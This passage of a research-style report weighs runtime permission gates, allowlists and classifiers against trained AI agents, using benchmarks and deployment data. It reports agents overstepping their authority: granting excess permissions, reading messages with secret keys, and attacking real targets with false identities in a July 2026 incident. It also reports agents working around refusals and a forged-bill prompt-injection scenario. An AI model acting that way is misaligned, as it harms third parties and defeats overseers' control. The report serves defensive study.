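| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 79 | 0.53 | 86 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 84 | 0.97 | 90 | 2.88 |

At RoBERTa's loosest setting, 16% of tasks still lacked a permission they needed, and 41% had at least one they didn't need. Between the second and third settings, Haiku's excess risk roughly tripled, while only four more tasks in 100 got every permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a deployment standard of fewer than 10% of tasks missing a permission and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks need) of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested.

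With the middle setting, which Noyan recommends, RoBERTa denied a needed permission in 21% of tasks. No agent ran the tasks, so nobody knows how many would have failed. If an agent found another way to complete three-quarters of the affected tasks, about 5% of all tasks would fail. In the earlier invented example, the trained agent attempts a violation in 1% of tasks, and the gate stops 90% of those attempts. A violation would have to be nearly six times as bad as a failed task for that protection to justify the failures.

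Changing how allowlists are written can reduce both errors together. Yan and colleagues had the model first simulate the task and list everything it might access, then check whether the task supports each entry and how sensitive the entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had written overly tight lists, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. Noyan calculated that using a fixed allowlist for one troublesome permission, external email, would raise precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and lower the share of tasks missing a permission from 21% to 18%. The calculation used the same 100 test tasks, so it needs confirmation on new ones.

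Changing how a model reviews an agent's actions can block tasks that used to work, such as a customer's regular payment, even when it improves results overall. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compared ways of asking a model to review these actions. In five of six runs, switching from a direct question to a structured format led the model to approve some lawful requests it had denied and deny others it had approved, with net changes from −3 to +27. The paper warns that users frustrated by false denials may switch the guardrail off or grant broader permissions.

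### Rules from a written policy

Noyan also tested three rules drawn from the invented company's policy document. Noyan wrote them by hand, whereas a compiler generated Yu's gate automatically from a written policy. One rule removes an agent's ability to make web requests if it can also read the database, because an agent that can do both could leak data. The rule exempts the Data and Analytics department, whose analysts sometimes need both.

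Without the exemptions, the rules removed a permission in 7 of the 100 test tasks, and 6 of those removals were mistakes. With them, the rules never fired on RoBERTa's output and so had no effect. Noyan cautions that the lack of false denials was to be expected, since a language model had written the answer key from the same policy document. The rules and the answer key could therefore share a misreading.

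The rules did have an effect when Noyan assumed that an attacker had bypassed the classifier, leaving each agent with every permission its department might need. In three departments they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions, but they also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in Engineering, 22% in Security and 31% in Data and Analytics. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. The check ran before the task began and was based only on which permissions the department held. A check that blocked an agent only when it tried to use the second permission would in principle have allowed those 56 tasks, but Noyan did not test one.

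Noyan argues that researchers undervalue a backstop if they test it only while the layers in front of it are working. The same applies to an allowlist behind a trained agent, which may stop nothing in an ordinary test but a great deal when training fails. This is a good reason to test the allowlist with the training layer disabled. But that test measures the allowlist's value when training fails, which a developer still has to multiply by the chance of failure.

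### Permissions derived from existing systems

MiniScope starts from permissions that applications already publish. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account at another without the password. OAuth divides an account's functions, called methods, into scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. MiniScope takes from each service's documentation which methods each scope allows. When the agent submits a plan, a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

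minimise Σ cost(v) × x_v, so that every planned call has at least one granted scope that allows it.

Here x_v is 1 if the system grants scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of methods the scope allows. The solver is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one scope, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the set with the lowest total cost(v). The user approves any new scope, and a checker then blocks calls that the approved scopes don't allow.

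The set of scopes with the lowest score is not always the least powerful. In an invented example, three calls each have a scope with four methods, and these overlap so that together they allow seven. A broader scope allows the same seven and three more. Overlapping methods are counted once for each scope, so the narrow scopes score 12 in total and the broad one scores 10, and the solver would choose the broad one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. Two sets could have the same score and carry quite different risks.

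Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five language models on synthetic requests for ten real applications. The three proprietary models matched the solver's answer on 70% to 83% of requests, and the two open models on 20% to 34%. The solver's score is perfect by definition because its answers were the standard. On requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's scopes allowed 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many.

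The proprietary models rarely left out a scope that the plan needed, except in the two Outlook applications, where some scope names are misleading. This seems to conflict with AuthBench, where omissions were common. The results probably differ because MiniScope's models received the list of planned calls, while AuthBench's had to predict what the task would involve. If so, much of the difficulty in writing an allowlist is in making that prediction.

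The solver also found six over-privileged connectors in ChatGPT and Claude. Connectors link an assistant to an outside service. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that allowed 50 methods when 32 would have covered its advertised actions. The extra methods included changing and deleting emails, though the connector was described as read-only. These findings date from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

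MiniScope adds only 1% to 6% to an agent's running time, but it takes more of the user's attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. It also controls access only to whole methods, so it could withhold `authorise_debit` but could not restrict whom `send_money` pays.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, derive permissions from the agent's own code instead. Before deployment, their system finds the agent's tools, runs each one to confirm what it does, and labels those that change something as high-risk. Across 500 test agents it missed 0.3% of tools and invented none. While the agent works, a filter adjusts the tools at each step:

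- If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it gets all the low-risk tools.
- If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets exactly the tools it proposed.
- If it proposes both, it gets the low-risk tools and must propose the others again later.

A model acting as judge then approves or rejects each high-risk call. The judge is very important because the filter grants `send_money` to an assistant that proposes only a payment to R. Dale. When Betser and colleagues removed the judge, more attacks succeeded. The judge sees only a summary of progress, not the agent's reasoning. Another model writes that summary partly from tool outputs, so a forged bill could still influence the judge indirectly.

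On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM let through fewer attacks than any of the benchmark's own defences, and its agent completed more tasks than the unprotected one, with or without an attack. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost twice as much. Some of the gain in completed tasks probably comes from the progress summary rather than from narrower permissions, since completion fell significantly without the summary.

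A developer can look for unneeded entries in an allowlist by removing them one at a time. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for instruction files that coding agents read, because an attacker can use such files to request excessive access. Their system removes one permission and runs the task in a sandbox without it. If the result passes the same functional tests as before, the permission was unnecessary for that task. The method can mislead when two permissions are substitutes. The bank assistant might pay by direct debit if `send_money` were removed, and by transfer if `authorise_debit` were removed instead. Both permissions would then look unnecessary, although the assistant needs one of them.

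### Rules fixed before or after reading the bill

None of these methods resolves the case where the correct value is in untrusted text. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, and the payee's account number appears only there. A rule written before the assistant opens the file cannot include the number, and a rule written afterwards may allow a payment to R. Dale if the bill is forged.

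| Rule for the payee's account | Genuine bill | Forged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, only accounts already known | Refuses the payment | Refuses the payment |
| Fixed in advance, any account | Allows the payment | Allows a payment to R. Dale |
| Updated from the bill | Allows the payment | Allows a payment to R. Dale if the writer believes the bill |
| Customer confirms the account | Allows it after a question | Depends on whether the customer notices |

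Fixed rules keep an attacker's text out of the allowlist, but they have to either refuse values that nobody knew in advance or permit values that nobody has checked. Updated rules can be both narrow and useful, but they can let whoever wrote the file influence the rule. In the Progent experiments, this happened only with the weaker rule writers, so the rule writer's skill matters. But even a skilled rule writer can't distinguish a perfect forgery from a genuine bill by its text alone.

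*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a strict system that authorises only the operations and argument values that the user's request implies. To test it, the researchers extended AgentDojo to 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls. They named their benchmark AuthBench, but it is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Where a task refers to a file or web address, the benchmark includes both the original wording, which the system should block, and a version with the values spelled out, which it should allow. It therefore counts a refusal to pay a bill as correct until the user types in the account number. That is defensible as security, but it leaves the user to do much of the assistant's work.

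*Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes a compromise for coding agents. A policy lists in advance some permissions that the agent can activate when needed, but the agent cannot add new ones. The system withdraws each permission when the part of the task that needed it ends. A bank could list the accounts of the major utility companies in the same way. The assistant would activate permission to pay City Power after reading the bill and lose it after paying, which would also prevent an accidental second payment. A forged bill could at worst make the assistant choose the wrong utility. A small local supplier would still be missing from the list, so the bank would need another trusted record or the customer's confirmation for that payment.

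### Whether the rule writer and the agent make the same mistakes

If a model writes the allowlist, the list's benefit depends on whether it blocks the particular bad calls that the trained agent still attempts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent attempts a bad call in 1% of tasks and the list wrongly permits 10% of bad calls overall. If these errors are unrelated, bad calls run in 0.1% of tasks. If the list permits every bad call this agent attempts, they run in 1% of tasks and the list adds no protection. Both cases are consistent with the same error rates, so a developer cannot tell which one applies by measuring the agent and the rule-writing model separately.

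There is good reason to expect an agent and the model that writes its allowlist to make some of the same mistakes, since two models trained on similar text may read a vague request in the same way. In Qu and colleagues' folder-tidying example, a model that mistakes the old password file for rubbish might both delete it as an agent and permit its deletion as a rule writer. AuthBench also found that each model had a characteristic way of failing, tending to write lists that were either too broad or too tight. This suggests that using one model for both jobs would be risky, but it does not establish that the model would make mistakes on the same files in both jobs.

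Some systems base an agent's permissions on the agent's own proposals. MiniScope computes the smallest permissions for a plan the agent submits. If the plan includes an unnecessary direct debit, the solver finds the smallest scope that allows it, and the user's approval is the only independent check. AgenTRIM's filter also follows the agent's proposals, so its judge has to catch the bad ones.

The case for independence is strongest when the writer sees only trusted text. Zhu and colleagues describe several earlier systems in which a separate model reads only trusted sources and writes a policy for the task. A forged bill that fools the assistant cannot mislead this writer, which never reads it. The separation should also help with escalation after tool errors, because a writer that completes the list before the task starts never sees the timeout that leads an agent to try `authorise_debit`.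 Neither advantage applies to a vague request, because the agent and the writer both read it.

Trusted text can also contain untrusted material. Zhu and colleagues warn that users may paste material from web pages into a request, and Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if an attacker has altered the task description. Training the agent does not protect the rule writer from this.

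The Progent results give some indirect evidence that an allowlist and an agent fail independently under prompt injection. Fixed rules written by GPT-4o protected a GPT-4o agent about as well as fixed rules written by other models, so using the same model for both jobs did no obvious harm. But the agent had no least-privilege training, and the attacks came through text that the models writing the fixed rules had not read. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the rule writer and the agent would misread a request in the same way.

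Overlap between the model that writes the allowlist and the agent might also reduce false denials. If the writer lists `send_money` for paying a bill and the agent calls that tool, the gate will permit the call. A writer from another model family might list a different tool, which would block the payment. A developer who chooses a different model to make the errors more independent should therefore measure task completion again.

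To settle the question, researchers could take two trained agents from different model families and have each family's model write allowlists for the same tasks, using only trusted text. They would run the agents without a gate, have an independent scorer identify the excess-authority calls, and check how many of these each list permits. If p(i, j) is the share of agent i's bad calls that writer j permits, the extra overlap from using the same family is

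½ [p(A, A) + p(B, B) − p(A, B) − p(B, A)].

A positive value means a list misses more of an agent's bad calls when both come from the same family. A value of zero would not prove independence, because both families might share the same blind spots. The researchers would also need lists written by people and scripted bad calls for the same tasks. If a model's list permits the agents' real attempts more often than comparable scripted calls, the list's errors coincide with the agents' errors. Live runs with the allowlist enforced would then show what the agents do after a call is blocked.

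If an agent attempts a bad call in 1% of tasks, the test would need about 10,000 tasks to produce 100 bad calls, which would be enough to distinguish a list that permits 10% of them from one that permits 30%. Vague requests would produce bad calls faster, and they are also where the rule writer and the agent seem most likely to make the same mistakes. Researchers should report results for vague requests separately from those for injections and tool errors, since a rule writer's mistakes about forged bills could be nearly independent of the agent's even if both make the same mistake about which files count as rubbish.

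## Evidence from deployed agents

Most experiments on trained agents and gates used small models and invented tasks. Deployed agents run on much larger models, for people who make vague requests and write their own permission rules. Observing these agents can show which excess-authority calls still occur and how often gates refuse calls in ordinary work. Such observation is less useful for measuring a gate's benefit, because companies rarely run the same work both with and without the gate.

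### Rules and a classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code has the best-documented gate in wide use. It originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file, and they accepted about 93% of these prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode in which a language model makes many of these decisions instead. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

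Auto mode first applies a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and any rules the user has added for particular commands. It also permits edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether the user authorised the action.

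The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions hidden in a file never reach it. But it also can't check where a value came from. If the bank assistant used such a classifier, the classifier wouldn't receive the electricity bill, so it couldn't tell whether an account number came from the bill or the assistant had made it up.

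A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked (%) | Overeager actions missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Both passes | 0.4 | 17 |

The second pass removed about 95% of the false denials but more than doubled the misses. With only 52 actions, a 17% miss rate is consistent with a true rate of roughly 8% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

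After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system involves the user. Progent's default message doesn't warn against workarounds.

### Why an allowlist would have a different miss rate

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An allowlist doesn't assess consent, so the classifier's 17% miss rate doesn't predict an allowlist's, which depends on how narrow its entries are.

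Strengthening a classifier can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. By contrast, removing an entry from an allowlist can't let through a call that the list used to block, although it may block more legitimate calls.

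A classifier's miss rate covers only the calls that reach it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode as a whole missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and that 36.8% of all state-changing actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

### The allowlists that users write for themselves

Researchers usually test tight allowlists, but users of a coding agent have a reason to loosen theirs, because every entry they add saves them from answering a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly as permissive because a program can run other commands. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with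 a rule. Even if they are shares of those with a rule, about 24% of active users had an entry so broad that their allowlist restricted very little.

Auto mode suspends allowlist rules that Anthropic has listed as dangerous while it is running, though Anthropic acknowledges that the list can't be complete. A developer who relies on an allowlist alone would need a similar check on the entries users add.

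Users also state many limits that permission rules cannot enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's written instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier labeled 16.6% of the rules as enforceable by the product's built-in controls. People checked a sample of those labels and found only 35% correct, which would put the true share nearer 6%. For example, "never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. For rules that the built-in controls can't enforce, the project depends on the model's training or some other control.

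### Current models still exceed their scope

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for a model trained to stay within its authority. In the simulation mentioned earlier, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

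Some of the flagged turns were clear cases of excess authority. In one, the user wanted an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. In another, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra used a service's secret key to read Slack messages without authorisation. These cases resemble the over-privileged choices small models make on ToolPrivBench, but they are much rarer.

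At an attempt rate of 0.063%, the hypothetical gate that blocks 90% of attempts and loses 3% of tasks would be worth having only if a violation were more than about 53 times as bad as a failed task. Deleting a company's data could easily be that bad. The true attempt rate may also be higher, because OpenAI tested only one turn of each task and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

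Harder conditions produced much higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often asked the user for permission first but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, so a request for approval doesn't reliably prevent an action if the model can proceed without it.

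OpenAI also tested how models respond to refusals. In one test, a second model blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did. In another test, the agent met an ordinary restriction in its environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The tasks differed, and the second test mostly involved low stakes, so the wording of the refusals may not explain all of the difference between the two tests. The results are still another reason to make an allowlist's refusals explicit.

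In some tests, the agent attempts nothing that a gate would need to stop. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code through 288 episodes that included attacks. The agent completed every task, proposed no unauthorised changes and triggered no refusals, so the experiment couldn't measure the gate's benefit. The episodes covered only 24 different tasks, so they may not have been independent. Even if they were, the result would be consistent with a true attempt rate as high as about 1%.

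### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents being tested on a cybersecurity challenge took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

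The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for. The rate of 10 in 122 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a bank's assistant would overstep. But the mistake in the instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

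Both models had been through their developers' usual training, and AISI had assumed that this made explicit limits on internet use unnecessary. The incident is strong evidence against relying on training alone when a task is very hard and the agent has access it doesn't need. The agents used a connection that AISI had left open and did not break out of their test environment, so the incident isn't evidence that runtime allowlists fail. AISI concluded that containment should not rely on a model to stay within its boundaries, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to this type of test.

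Both safeguards failed in the Hugging Face break-in the same month, described earlier. The agents, running with some of the model's protections disabled, acted outside the scope of their task, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the gap in their isolation to a shared service. An allowlist on the agents' own tool calls would have helped only if it or another control had also limited what that service could do for them.

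Anthropic describes three less dramatic cases from ordinary work in which auto mode stopped actions by Anthropic's own agents. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public website. Yang and colleagues produced the same pattern, escalation after a tool error, in small models. Three selected examples can't establish a rate, but they show that the pattern also occurs outside benchmarks.

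### Adding a layer to a current model

A few recent tests compare the same frontier model with and without extra protection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios for Anthropic, ten times on each model, with the product's automatic reviewer on and with all permission checks off. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

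| Model | Added layer | Successful attacks or harmful outcomes (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex's reviewer | 19.03 → 5.83 |
| Three recent Claude models, average | Claude Code's auto mode | 0.09 → 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Confirmation policy | 18.8 → 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Confirmation policy | 3.4 → 3.0 |

None of these layers is an allowlist, and the confirmation policy is only an instruction. But the pattern matches Yu's result with a small model, in which a second layer adds less the better the model behaves without it. The 0.09% rate for the Claude models is about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Anthropic commissioned that test, and the attackers had optimised their prompts against an older Claude model, so new attacks might succeed more often.

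The last two rows also suggest that coverage can fall along with the attempt rate. The policy prevented 57% of Sol's harmful outcomes but only 12% of Astra's, though the drop in Astra's rate from 3.4% to 3.0% could be chance.

Two layers can also miss the same dangerous commands. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the overlap is a reason not to estimate how often two layers both fail by multiplying their miss rates.

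Data from real sessions are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### What official and industry guidance recommends

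Six national cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. The guidance covers risks from agents' own behaviour as well as from attackers, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks. The law firm A&O Shearman adds that organisations should build in security controls from the start and extend agents' use gradually.

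Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They say that the most critical design pattern for agent security is deny-by-default at the tool call, which blocks any call that isn't explicitly allowed, and that "the model is never the control". AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a deterministic check outside the agent, with rules that can depend on the user's role and the tool's arguments. It also recommends human review before consequential changes and a quarterly search for unused permissions.

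OpenAI's emphasis is different. OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main way to prevent misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

These recommendations follow sound security principles, but they don't measure how much protection a gate adds to a trained agent. AWS also sells the gateway it recommends.

Google offers a commercial gate that isn't deterministic. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes a preview version from November 2026, in which a language model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with company rules written in ordinary language. A bank could write "pay only the company that the customer asked us to pay" without listing any names. But Google warns that verdicts may vary, and it recommends testing the gate without enforcement and using other controls alongside it. The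 gate also doesn't check streamed responses.

### How often gates refuse calls in use

Nobody appears to have published a log from a deployed gate with each refusal labeled right or wrong. The closest figure comes from *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic (Vorwerck, 2026), which reports that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May at Gusto, a business software company, contained a refusal by auto mode. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier makes a practical difference.

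The figure alone can't show that. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as in Anthropic's test, and its errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. So every refusal at Gusto could in principle be a mistake. One Gusto engineer says the refusals he met made sense, which counts against this, but he doesn't say what share were wrong.

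The same article gives some idea of how much work it takes to maintain allowlists. Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, had found it tedious to curate lists of approved commands by hand, and the lists kept blocking commands that employees had chained together. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and leave the rest to the classifier. These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, so they probably leave out companies that had more trouble with auto mode.

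Companies could collect better data with tools they already have. AWS lets developers run a gate in log-only mode, which lets every call through but records the ones the gate would have refused. A bank could have staff check a sample of those recorded calls to see how many were needed for customers' tasks. This would give the rate of false denials but, as with any replay of ungated runs, not the number of tasks that would have failed because of them.
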